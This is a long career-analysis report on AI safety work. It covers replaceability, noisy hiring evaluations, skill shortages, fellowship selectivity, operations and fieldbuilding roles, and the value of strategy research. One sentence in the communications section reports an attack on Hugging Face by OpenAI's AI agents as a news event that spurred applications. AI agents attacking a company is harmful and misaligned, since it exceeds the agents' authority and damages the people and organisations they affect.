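This is different from personal fit, which is how well someone would do in a job compared with others who might hold it. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example in which the two conflict. Carlie would produce 7 units in outreach or 2 in research, and Dave would produce 4 or 1. If each role has one place, the highest possible total is 8, with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research. Dave should therefore take the research job even though it fits him worse,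 since he is 50% as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach.

Comparative advantage matters here only because places are limited. If the organisation could use two researchers and did not need an operations manager, A and B should both do research and produce 18. It also matters only if people adjust to each other's choices. If B has already taken the operations job and refuses to move, A should do research.

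Todd and a colleague, Matt, once made this comparison when both were considering running 80,000 Hours or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would be the better chief executive and Matt the better earner, so Todd took the job, though earning might have been his best option if he had ignored what Matt could do.

Comparative advantage is easy to misuse. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post by someone who recruits for the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes applicants who are superb at maintaining their company's obscure database and conclude that they should stay and leave charity jobs to others. But a charity may need a mediocre graphic designer more than the company needs the world's best database specialist. The post also points out that applicants rarely know who else is available. The hiring manager does, so it is sensible to apply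 and let the manager compare.

### How unequal and how predictable performance is

How much Ana adds depends partly on the gap in ability between her and Ben. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a spreadsheet to model that gap under two assumptions about how ability is distributed. If ability follows a normal curve, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it follows a log-normal curve, as income roughly does, a few people are far better than the rest. A larger pool then contains more near rivals but is also more likely to include one exceptional person. In the model, the second effect is larger, so the top candidate becomes harder to replace as more people apply.

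That result depends on how unequal performance is. With a less spread-out log-normal curve, the gap stays constant however many people apply. 80,000 Hours is unsure which curve describes real jobs. It had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine. It suspects that output is much more unequal in academic research, although citation counts probably exaggerate the inequality. Applicants are also not a random sample, since the least suitable people rarely apply and the most able may want a more senior job.

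Even when performance is very unequal, only the top few people are hard to replace. In the log-normal model, the gap in performance between the tenth- and eleventh-best applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the best and second-best. The last person admitted to a fellowship with ten places is therefore probably much more replaceable than the person hired for a single job.

All of this assumes that employers can tell who is best. If the scores they give candidates have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance (an illustrative figure) and both are normally distributed, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in scores predicts a gap of only 0.15 standard deviations in performance. The gaps also shrank when 80,000 Hours added random errors to its model. An employer may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that its first choice is much better than its second.

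*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) offers a small piece of evidence on how well first impressions predict later assessments. It gives figures from an anonymous senior researcher who had met 60 junior people already motivated to work on AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

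These ratings are weak evidence about ability. They come from one person, who reconstructed the first impressions years later and did not take the figures too seriously. Hindsight may have made the remembered first impressions more like the later ones, so that the error looks smaller than it was. But some of the changes may be real improvement that no interviewer could have foreseen. Still, it would be rash to abandon a career because of one meeting with an expert.

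LawrenceC gives several reasons for the noise. First-round reviewers at one leading AI doctoral programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application, and nerves or a lucky question can change an interview's result. Beth Barnes, who was then running an AI evaluations project, remained uncertain about people even after extended work trials. A newcomer's rate of growth mattered more than current skill, and results depended on things like how much attention she had given the person. She had nearly lost research jobs herself before running the project. However, such stories come from people who eventually succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often rejected applicants go on to do well.

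### Cheap tests of fit

When one assessment is unreliable, it helps to average several. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of assessments, so averaging four would halve it. But people who read the same CV will make similar mistakes, so it is better to use different kinds of tests.

A short project is the easiest way to start testing personal fit. Someone curious about policy could spend two weekends drafting a response to a government consultation, and someone considering operations could organise a small conference. The project should resemble the ordinary work of the job, and someone who does that job should judge the result. It also helps to decide beforehand what result would count against continuing, because almost any outcome can look encouraging afterwards.

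A failed test in one role is only weak evidence of how well someone would fit other roles. One researcher who commented on LawrenceC's post had done three AI safety internships in different areas, and felt fairly mediocre in each, before finding that work on the inner mechanisms of AI models suited him well. Paid trials with different employers are a better test than a project because they show how someone works with colleagues and under supervision. They also take days of the candidate's and employer's time, so they are most worthwhile after a project or an interview has gone well.

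Applying widely is often worthwhile even when each application will probably fail. Suppose an application takes ten hours and has a 5% chance of success. Getting an offer would then take 200 hours on average, or about five weeks of full-time work, which is modest for a job that someone may hold for years. Twenty such applications would give a 64% chance of at least one offer if the outcomes were independent, but the real chance is lower because employers look for similar things. 80,000 Hours adds that many people underestimate themselves and that people get better at applying with practice.

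Large applicant pools sharply reduce a candidate's chance of being hired. If ability follows a normal curve and employers judge it perfectly, someone two standard deviations above average has about an 80% chance of being the best of ten applicants but only a 10% chance of being the best of a hundred. Imperfect assessment gives applicants who aren't the best a better chance, but a long application for a very popular post may still be a poor use of time. Repeated rejections after different kinds of test are much stronger evidence of poor fit than a single rejection.

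An applicant who receives an offer can ask the employer about replaceability. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how much the other candidates would achieve in the role, what they would do if they did not get it, and how large an annual donation the employer would accept in place of the applicant. Employers have a reason to exaggerate when recruiting, so their answers are worth checking against what they did the last time their first choice declined.

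## Which skills organisations find hardest to hire

An applicant is hardest to replace when employers can find few others with the same skills. Almost all the published evidence on which skills are scarce concerns AI safety, and much of it comes from organisations that train or recruit people for the field.

### What a shortage can mean

Employers and recruiters use "shortage" in at least three senses. An organisation may have vacancies it cannot fill. It may have no vacancy but be able to achieve much more with one extra worker. Or it may need a rare kind of person, such as an experienced manager who also understands AI research and will accept a nonprofit salary. The evidence needed for these claims is, respectively, how long posts stay open, what an extra hire would achieve, and how many applicants meet the requirements.

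80,000 Hours promoted the idea of "talent gaps" in 2015 and later accepted part of the blame for the confusion that followed. Its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) points out that fields usually lack specific skills, and that a very specific need may mean most people can't easily help. In 80,000 Hours' survey that year, organisations would have paid a lot to keep their recent hires, but hiring more people wasn't necessarily their priority, because a hiring round takes staff time and can end in a bad choice. A shortage also doesn't make a job easy to get. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as average would still reject most of them.

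Higher pay does not always solve the problem. Suppose an organisation pays ten people $100,000 each and must offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone's pay to match, the new hire costs it $210,000 a year.

### Skills in 3,654 job postings

Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 AI safety and security jobs from 540 organisations on its job board. The charity tags each job with the main skills it needs, often more than one. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings, followed by policy (24.4%), software engineering (20.7%), operations (about 15% to 19%) and information security (18.7%). The operations figure is a range because 80,000 Hours counted strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024.

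| Type of job | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| At AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| At nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| At public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| At universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
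| Leadership posts, all employers | 349 | Management 52.4%, operations 35.5%, policy 33.8% |

The research tag covers more than technical research. About a quarter of the postings tagged research were also tagged policy, and nearly half of all policy postings called for research skills. The public-sector row mostly reflects one employer, the UK's AI Security Institute, which posted 215 of the 386 jobs.

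Only 8.6% of the leadership posts had the research tag, which suggests that people without a research background can reach the top of these organisations. The true share may be higher, because leadership posts were counted by words such as "Chief", "Head" and "Director" in the job title, which would miss a research lead or a principal scientist. The tags also record only the main skills, and a director may need to understand research without doing any.

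How often employers advertise for a skill doesn't show how hard they find it to hire. AI companies advertise heavily for information security, for example, but they may be able to recruit from banks and software firms, which employ many people with those skills. The 80,000 Hours job board doesn't record how many qualified people applied or how long a post stayed open. It also leaves out jobs that employers fill privately, especially senior ones, and jobs that 80,000 Hours decides aren't worth listing. One posting may also lead to several hires.

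Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, which are short, usually paid programmes in which participants carry out a project under a mentor. In April 2026 Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs the Astra fellowship, estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and that programmes for all other roles would train about 300. The job board had listed an average of about 520 research jobs and 690 other jobs a year. On these figures, there would be four or five new research fellows for each research job listed, but fewer than one non-research fellow for every two other jobs.

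The comparison is crude because employers have probably increased their hiring since 2023 and some people attend several fellowships. People mostly learn project management and accounting in ordinary jobs, so a lack of fellowships for these roles need not mean a lack of candidates. The figures are better evidence that new researchers face stiff competition than that candidates for other roles are scarce.

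### What hiring managers report

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Interviewees described a shortage of supervisors, which leads employers to look for people who can work independently from the start. Employers give more weight to the opinion of someone who has worked with the candidate than to interviews or even publications. Some larger organisations had supervisors to spare but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount.

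Employers disagreed about how to test candidates. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could do good research without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. For governance jobs, the main gap was direct experience of government.

BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. Years of experience in AI safety mattered less, and a strong record on similar projects elsewhere could replace them. An engineer might have built complex systems at a large technology company, or a policy lead might have worked in government. Caring about the risk mattered partly because most of these employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries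 of large technology companies.

Neither set of interviews is a representative survey. MATS describes its account as a synthesis of impressions, based on fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. MATS published a similar account in 2024. When a reader asked how well the predictions in that account had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

The interviewers also have something to gain. BlueDot ends by inviting readers to take its free 30-hour course, which it says employers regard as a strong signal of motivation. MATS asks for donations towards its next fellowship. Kairos and Constellation gave their figures while recruiting for a new residency that trains generalists, the people they consider scarcest. But MATS's main finding, that employers have too few supervisors to take on junior researchers, is easier to believe because it is awkward for an organisation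 that mainly trains them.

In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for, which is some evidence for the generalist shortage. But they were ranking skills for the whole movement, and a skill can be more valuable in global health than in AI safety.

### Hundreds of applicants and few who qualify

Job-seekers often find this hard to reconcile with their own experience. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why a field that claims to need workers turns so many away. It seemed to him that new jobs on the charity's job board attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. In a discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, someone from 80,000 Hours recalled about 500 applications in a recent hiring round for advisers, but suspected that many less familiar jobs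 on the board received few or none from the same community.

According to Kairos and Constellation, a research posting often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research posting may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the core requirements of general competence, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to reducing the risk. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people.

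A large pool of applicants can include very few who qualify. Suppose 300 people apply for a job that requires three skills, and a fifth of them have each skill. If the skills are unrelated, only two or three applicants will have all three. If the employer is willing to teach one of the skills on the job, twelve will qualify.

Experience and commitment may be even harder to find together. Many people who have followed AI safety closely are early in their careers, while most people who have run large teams did so in other fields. Employers often have to choose between a committed junior candidate and an experienced one from another field.

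Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave Nick two explanations. Applicants with impressive credentials often lack the particular skills and background knowledge a job requires, and organisations may not have the management capacity to take on more staff. Nick answered that employers can be this selective only because they have plenty of applicants. He argued that during the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. He thought that if organisations lack managers, more money should go into middle management and training.

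Saying "we need more people" is misleading when employers mean they need a few unusual people. The comparison with technology companies is less convincing, because a company with thousands of employees can manage with a few poor hires, but at a nonprofit with ten staff, one new person who needs constant help may slow everyone down.

In another reply to Nick, Alex Parry drew on conversations with mid-career professionals to argue that employers give too much weight to experience within effective altruism, so someone with two years in the movement can beat a far more experienced outsider. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls the result a failure of the job market, in which able people give up and find work in other fields. Whether the shortage is real depends on whether commitment and knowledge of the field predict good work. If they don't, employers could reduce the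 shortage by changing what they look for. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for non-research jobs.

### How selective the fellowships are

Many fellowships reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, puts its own rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1% to 5%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7%. Mentors ranked another 63 applicants highly enough for the waiting list.

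About 6.4% of applicants who chose empirical research as one of their tracks received offers, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

Low acceptance rates understate the share of applicants who get into at least one programme, because the same people apply to many. Suppose ten fellowships have 30 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all of them. Each fellowship accepts 3% of applicants, but up to 30% of them get a place somewhere.

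AI safety programmes still have too few places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that far more people apply for fellowships, courses and projects than organisations can accept, and urges organisations to use rejection letters to direct people to other opportunities. However, several programmes leave places unfilled because too few applicants meet their standards.

Programmes are already responding to the demand. MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year, and for autumn 2026 it added a track for founders and fieldbuilders and another for biosecurity. This could ease some shortages before someone who starts retraining now is ready to apply. 80,000 Hours noticed a similar change in 2018, when some jobs that had been hard to fill two years earlier attracted more good applicants than employers could tell apart.

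### Where technical research still needs people

Technical research is still short of people who can supervise others. If a senior researcher can guide four juniors and already has four, hiring a fifth junior will add little, while hiring a second supervisor makes room for four more. Supervisors do not need to be outstanding researchers, so some people who plan to do their own research might achieve more by managing other people's research.

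MATS also found a shortage of research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and plan projects without constant guidance. Employers currently prefer people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. But most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Frontier AI companies need senior software engineers to put safety methods into products, and mostly find them among their existing staff.

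Kairos and Constellation think that each additional researcher now adds less than the last, especially outside the top 10% by ability. They give no measurements and explicitly avoid ranking research against generalist work by impact. If they are right, one reason may be that a few researchers produce most of the valuable results, so an average newcomer will never add much. Another may be that nobody has time to supervise newcomers, many of whom would become useful once the field had more supervisors. The interviews support the second explanation more than the first.

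Even if the top tenth do most of the valuable work, applications are a poor way to find them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. In three earlier cohorts, the application data explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that it can hope to identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking those in the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

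These percentages are imprecise because each cohort's figure is based on fewer than 70 people. Mentors could rate only people MATS had admitted, which probably makes applications look less informative than they would be across all applicants. Fitting several predictors to so few people makes applications look more informative than they are.

Mentors also disagree about what makes a strong candidate. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) found that mentors who study the inner workings of AI models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those who work on controlling and overseeing AI favoured software engineering and soft skills. A single overall score can therefore miss people whom some mentors want. MATS advanced 14 applicants to the last stage by a special route because of their coding test results. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants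 who had advanced in the usual way. In the earlier cohorts, however, the same test did little to predict how well fellows performed.

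## Operations, management, founding and communications work

An accountant at a vaccine charity or a recruiter at an AI safety nonprofit reduces risk only through what their colleagues get done, such as designing vaccines or testing AI models. Managers, founders and most writers also reduce risk only through other people's work, so the value of all these jobs depends on how much they change that work and on whether it is worth doing.

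### The multiplier model

Suppose a head of operations joins a research organisation with 20 staff and raises their output by 10%. That is equivalent to adding two workers. But if the next-best candidate would have raised output by 7%, hiring this person instead adds only 3% of 20, or 0.6 of a worker. In general, the gain is N × (a − b), where N is the number of staff, a is the improvement this person makes and b is the improvement the next-best candidate would have made.

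| Situation | Useful output added, in workers |
|---|---|
| The post would otherwise stay empty | 2.0 |
| The next candidate would raise output by 7% | 0.6 |
| The same, but half the team's work is useless | 0.3 |
| The same, but the team's work does as much harm as useful work does good | −0.6 |

In the last row, a skilled manager does more damage than a mediocre one, so people in support roles need to judge whether the research is worth doing.

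A 10% gain is also larger than it sounds. In a 40-hour week, it equals four hours for each of the 20 staff, or 80 in total, which is twice what the new employee works. To save that much by taking over colleagues' chores, the new employee would have to finish them in half the time. Larger gains usually have to come from better decisions, such as hiring a stronger researcher or ending a hopeless project six months early.

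Suppose the same person could instead be a researcher who produces one worker's output, where the next candidate would produce 0.8. By taking the research job, they would add 0.2 of a worker, so the operations job looks three times as good. But if their lead over the next operations candidate is one percentage point instead of three, the two jobs are equally good. Nobody can measure a research team's output to within 1%, so the choice usually depends on judgement.

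### Operations

Finance, law, payroll and human resources need professional training, and people who have done this work elsewhere can usually do it at a safety nonprofit without knowing much about AI. These specialists keep the organisation solvent and legal, and save researchers time. The benefit to researchers disappears if new forms and approvals take up more of their time than the specialists save.

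Programme and talent work includes choosing fellows, matching them with mentors and deciding whom to invite to a workshop. Kairos and Constellation, the organisations behind the Generator Residency for generalists, argue that this work needs real knowledge of the field, because a newcomer would miss the best opportunities. An organiser who can't tell a promising proposal from a fashionable one may choose the wrong people, even if the programme runs efficiently.

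*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* draws on seven interviews and one written response from people who run AI safety organisations. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, who learned enough about the field within weeks and, according to the interviewee, made the organisation much more efficient. At another organisation, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would. The organisation had to correct their work and train them further.

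Both stories are anonymous and include no figures, but they suggest that operational skill can be harder to learn than knowledge of AI safety. The interviewee who had done the most hiring put the highest value on experience at other nonprofits, which have similar funding cycles and legal duties.

Another interviewee thought organisations were as short of written procedures as they were of people. When an employee leaves, their knowledge of how things work is often lost. An operations manager who writes this knowledge down can keep raising a team's output for years after leaving, a benefit the calculation above leaves out.

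Some talent work serves many employers at once. Kairos (2026) is building Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share what they have learned about applicants and programme participants who consent. This could prevent a lot of duplicated screening. It could also spread one organisation's mistaken judgement to other employers, which is a serious risk because first impressions seem unreliable in this field. Candidates will be able to see their profiles, add to them or opt out.

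### Research managers, executives and chiefs of staff

A research manager helps researchers plan their projects, meet deadlines and get unstuck. Research managers handle the parts of supervision that don't need a senior scientist, which eases the shortage of supervisors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which reports the views of MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, says that good research managers often aren't great researchers. Some have been project managers or executive coaches. These jobs are hard to fill partly because people who care about AI safety tend to want to do the research themselves.

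People still disagree about how much technical knowledge a research manager needs. In the interviews, one person argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought newcomers could learn enough in weeks. The answer probably depends on the job. Keeping projects on schedule takes little technical knowledge, but recognizing when a project is no longer worth finishing takes a good deal.

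According to 80,000 Hours, executives who have managed and expanded a team of 30 or more are also scarce, and could be useful without much direct experience of AI. Growing organisations need them because having the founder approve everything works for a team of five but causes delays in a team of 30.

A chief of staff works for one leader and takes on whatever would free that leader's time. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes two chiefs of staff in their first months. Matt Handzel worked for Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation, and spent most of his time on recruiting. Eliana Du worked for the head of Constellation's events and visitors team, helping with everything from emails to the search for a chief executive. This work can have a large effect if the leader spends the freed time on decisions that shape the whole organisation, but hardly any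 if the leader spends it in more meetings. The job title is a poor guide to the role, since some chiefs of staff help to set strategy and others are really administrative assistants.

Many AI safety managers began as researchers and had no management training when they took over a team. Joe Hajj, another of the 27, interviewed more than ten of them and began piloting a course based on their difficulties. The pilot has no published results yet, but if better management raises output by even 2%, training ten managers with five staff each would add one worker's output a year.

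### Founding organisations

Founders create jobs that would not otherwise exist, so they largely avoid the problem of displacing another candidate. But they often hire people away from other useful work. Suppose a founder hires five people who would each have produced one unit a year at other safety organisations and who each produce 1.2 at the new one. The new organisation produces six units a year, but the field gains only one, before subtracting what the founder would have done otherwise. The gain is much larger if the founder brings in people from outside the field or does something that no existing organisation would do.

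Kairos is the best-documented recent case. It started in mid-2024 and had only three staff in January 2026. By then it had taken over SPAR, a part-time research training programme, which has since grown fivefold. Pathfinder, its programme for people who run university AI safety groups, went from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes, though it can't be sure how many would have done so anyway.

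SPAR existed before Kairos ran it, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Rising public interest in AI surely caused some of the growth, and a larger programme is not necessarily better. Still, three more researchers probably could not have given hundreds of people a first research project.

Coefficient Giving has granted Kairos $50 million over two years. Kairos has grown to 12 staff and plans to have 18 by the end of 2026. One commenter on the announcement warned that leaders who expand too fast can lose control of an organisation's direction. The commenter also worried about the number of new projects and suspected that Kairos was overestimating how clearly it could tell whether each one was succeeding.

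Kidd sees plenty of funding for new organisations, especially companies that work on AI security or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Companies can grow without donations, but they have to sell something. If customers will pay for more reliable chatbots but not for protection against catastrophe, a company may gradually shift its work to chatbots. A biosecurity company that makes cheap protective equipment is less exposed to this problem because it sells the safety measure itself. Todd also sees a shortage of people who can build organisations in biosecurity.

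### Fieldbuilding

Fieldbuilders try to bring new people into the field as well as raise the output of those already there. The gain from bringing people in is the number of people reached, times the increase in each person's chance of entering the field, times how much more good that person does there than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours argues that helping ten people into the field could easily do more good than one career of direct work. As with BlueDot's courses, the gain depends mostly on the increase in each person's chance of entering, which almost nobody measures.

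Estimates for longer chains of effects are even more sensitive to guesses. Suppose a workshop trains ten student organisers. If three of them start groups that would not otherwise exist, and each group brings two extra people into AI safety, the workshop has added six workers. If only one starts a group and it brings in one person, the workshop has added one worker.

Fieldbuilding can also lose people. A clumsy introduction may put off the most capable listeners, who often have high standards and other good options. 80,000 Hours thinks this is rare, but acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. In a survey by Coefficient Giving, over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a particular fieldbuilding project as a major influence on their path. Because the survey covered only people in the field, it can't measure how many others such projects drove away.

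The people recruited may also do harm. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that better safety work would let AI companies move faster. A university group organiser replied that AI safety is so neglected that a programme would probably be worthwhile even if it trained one capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, for every safety researcher. The commenter then supposed that AI progress needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If safety researchers are the ones in short supply, a programme that trains equal numbers of each could speed up AI. The organiser's argument may answer the worry that graduates will go into capabilities research, but not the worry that safety work helps companies. Fieldbuilders who worry about helping companies could concentrate on policy, or on research that companies have little commercial reason to do.

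### Communications and journalism

Communications staff explain an organisation's findings to officials, reporters and the public. The work reduces risk only if the right people notice it, understand it and act differently as a result. It fails if officials never see a briefing or have no power to act on it, and it can backfire if it ties AI safety to one political party.

Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* how a video about a scenario called AI 2027 alarmed her late in 2025. The video, from 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context, led her to take an introductory course on effective altruism and begin volunteering for AI safety organisations. Showing a video to one more viewer costs little, and if one viewer in 100,000 changed careers, a video seen by a million people would add ten workers.

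News can have the same effect without a campaign. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants mentioned Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. When events are already alarming people, communicators may add more by offering accurate explanations and something useful to do than by raising further alarm.

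Journalists, unlike communications staff, have to be free to criticise the organisations they cover. They can reduce risk by exposing a company's poor safety practices or by explaining a proposed law clearly to legislators. The Tarbell Fellowship trains writers to cover AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms, which creates reporting jobs instead of adding applicants for existing ones. If readers came to see such reporters as advocates for their funders, the stories would lose much of their value.

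Some writers need less technical knowledge than others. A public affairs professional commenting on Marais's account suggested that a communications officer at a research organisation must understand its work well enough to explain it, but needn't be able to predict whether its approach will succeed.

### University groups, residencies and incubators

Students can start by helping to run a university group. MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles that academic year. It calls the year an outlier and attributes the results partly to spotting promising students early and investing heavily in them. Groups can easily collapse when good organisers graduate. Most Pathfinder participants have so far pursued research, even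 though their experience would suit fieldbuilding.

The Generator Residency is the most prominent attempt to create an equivalent of the research fellowships for generalists. Its first 27 residents came to Berkeley for about three months in summer 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month, housing and a project budget. Besides the chiefs of staff and the management course, their projects included:

- the Lateral Workshop, a three-day September event for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety
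- the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course to help 15 technical people move into US policy
- a weekend in August to introduce 40 of the world's best debaters to AI safety
- proofreading, testing and publicity for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a publication by the AI Futures Project

Most of the projects set out to recruit, train or place other people, so their effect on risk lies several steps away.

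Kairos calls the first cohort successful but gives no figures for jobs gained or for what the projects changed. Before the residency began, the organisers hoped most residents looking for work would find full-time jobs at impactful organisations within 12 months of finishing. Whether they did can't be judged until summer 2027, and even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because the organisers chose people who were already promising.

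Gen Stream, a short London programme by early-career generalists, points out that Generator runs only once a year and only in the United States. Gen Stream is at an early stage and may not run if too few suitable people apply. SPAR has added a category of generalist projects, with mentors from Generator, Constellation and Kairos, according to *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*.

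Would-be founders can apply to incubators, including those run by Constellation, BlueDot, Catalyze and Halcyon. Kairos plans another for early 2027, aimed at non-technical projects whose founders already know the field well. Requiring this knowledge would exclude many of the experienced outsiders other organisations say they want.

### Getting in without contacts

By June 2026 Marais had spent six months treating her paid work as a side project. She had redesigned one AI safety organisation's website and part of another's for free, taken two career advice calls and attended a conference. People kept telling her that the field needed her skills, and she had some promising leads, but she had no contract.

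Advisers also told her repeatedly to write in public, to show that she understood the problem. She doubted this was a good use of time for someone in operations, as did Ben West, who hires generalists. He thought applicants should "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for", though he added that this is hard for some generalist jobs.

Another reader, Karen Maria Alston, asked whether the field was selecting people who could endure months of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Her career mentor was leaving because she needed an income. Marais had also heard rumours of organisations exploiting people who feel they must work unpaid to get in.

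After *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* was published, its interviewers spoke to 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field or had done so. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where they felt unable to keep trying. Most had come forward after reading the first article, which probably attracted people with complaints. But employers in the first round of interviews said they most often hired generalists through someone they already knew.

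West's reasons help explain this habit. He expects that advertising for a "senior" generalist would discourage talented young people, and that asking for someone "highly skilled" would mostly test applicants' confidence. Trusted contacts know what he means, but he acknowledges that relying on them keeps him from hiring people outside his circle.

Some outsiders do get hired. Joping Chai became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models, after working for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service. She spoke in May 2026 on a BlueDot panel called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Generator had recently turned down some of the audience, and *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes their frustration at hearing how urgently the field needed people like them.

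The word "generalist" causes part of the confusion. Kairos uses it for people who run programmes, teams and organisations. Marais uses it for specialists in anything other than research or policy, such as web design. *A generalist thinks in terms of problems* applies it to anyone, even a technical researcher, who looks for the most important problem and learns whatever is needed to solve it. A designer who hears that the field needs generalists may therefore spend months preparing for jobs that require experience running programmes.

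A short paid project would give employers and applicants better evidence of fit than another course or unpaid redesign. Mark Aiken, a commenter on Marais's account, suggested that organisations hire outsiders for defined tasks, such as improving a recruitment process or writing a communications strategy. The employer gets something useful even if the person isn't a good fit, and the applicant is paid and has finished work to show other employers.

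### Juniors or experienced outsiders

Kairos now estimates that its most promising junior participants need five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only about the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. Kairos mainly attributes the change to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Participants may therefore be starting sooner more because they take bigger personal risks than because they are better prepared.

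Several people in the first round of interviews thought the real shortage was of senior staff. They said a capable professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while good judgement about managing people or dealing with governments takes years to develop. Kidd also expects experienced managers to become more valuable as organisations delegate more work to AI, because someone will have to check the results and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

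The organiser of a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of a shortage, since the course already attracts many accomplished professionals who want to move into the field. Employers could still face a shortage if they rarely meet these professionals or can't judge their ability from an unfamiliar kind of CV. In that case, employers should change how they search before anyone trains more applicants.

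Junior candidates and senior candidates from outside the field often compete for different jobs. Kairos is hiring both, with base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000 for generalists and $140,000 to $195,000 for programme managers and heads of teams, and more in expensive cities. A recent graduate who has run a student group may be the better choice to support other groups, because they have just done similar work. For an organisation growing from 10 staff to 40, someone who has already managed such growth is the safer choice, even if they have to learn about AI safety on the job.

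## Strategy research and grantmaking

Strategy researchers try to work out which plans are worth carrying out, and grantmakers decide which ones a funder should pay for. Both jobs reduce risk only by improving other people's choices, whereas managers and operations staff help colleagues carry out a plan.

### What a finding is worth

A finding about priorities does good only if someone acts differently because of it. The value of information is the chance that a finding changes a decision, multiplied by the gain from the change.

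Suppose a funder is about to spend $10 million on programme A, and a researcher offers to study whether programme B would be better. The study has a 10% chance of correctly showing that B does 50% more good per dollar. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.5 × $10 million, or as much good as another $500,000 spent on A. The study also has a 4% chance of wrongly finding B better when it is only half as good as A, an expected loss of $200,000. This leaves a net gain of $300,000. If the funder acts on only half of the studies it reads, the value falls to $150,000.

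If the funder were making the same choice with $1 billion, the study would be worth $15 million. Strategy researchers therefore have good reason to seek the attention of large funders, governments and AI companies.

A funder choosing between two projects doesn't need a more precise estimate of one project's value if the other is better on every plausible estimate. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests looking for thresholds that would settle a funding decision, which can be easier than estimating a project's full effect on risk. It also considers counting papers, insights or policy engagement, which may rise roughly in line with impact. The number of papers is a poor measure, because ten papers that nobody acts on are less valuable than one memo that redirects a grant.

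### What strategy researchers do

Strategy researchers study which risks are likely to come first, which interventions would reduce them, and in what order events may unfold. For example, they ask how much AI progress would speed up once AI systems can do AI research. If they expect a large speedup, a funder might prefer projects that finish within a year to a ten-year effort to change the law.

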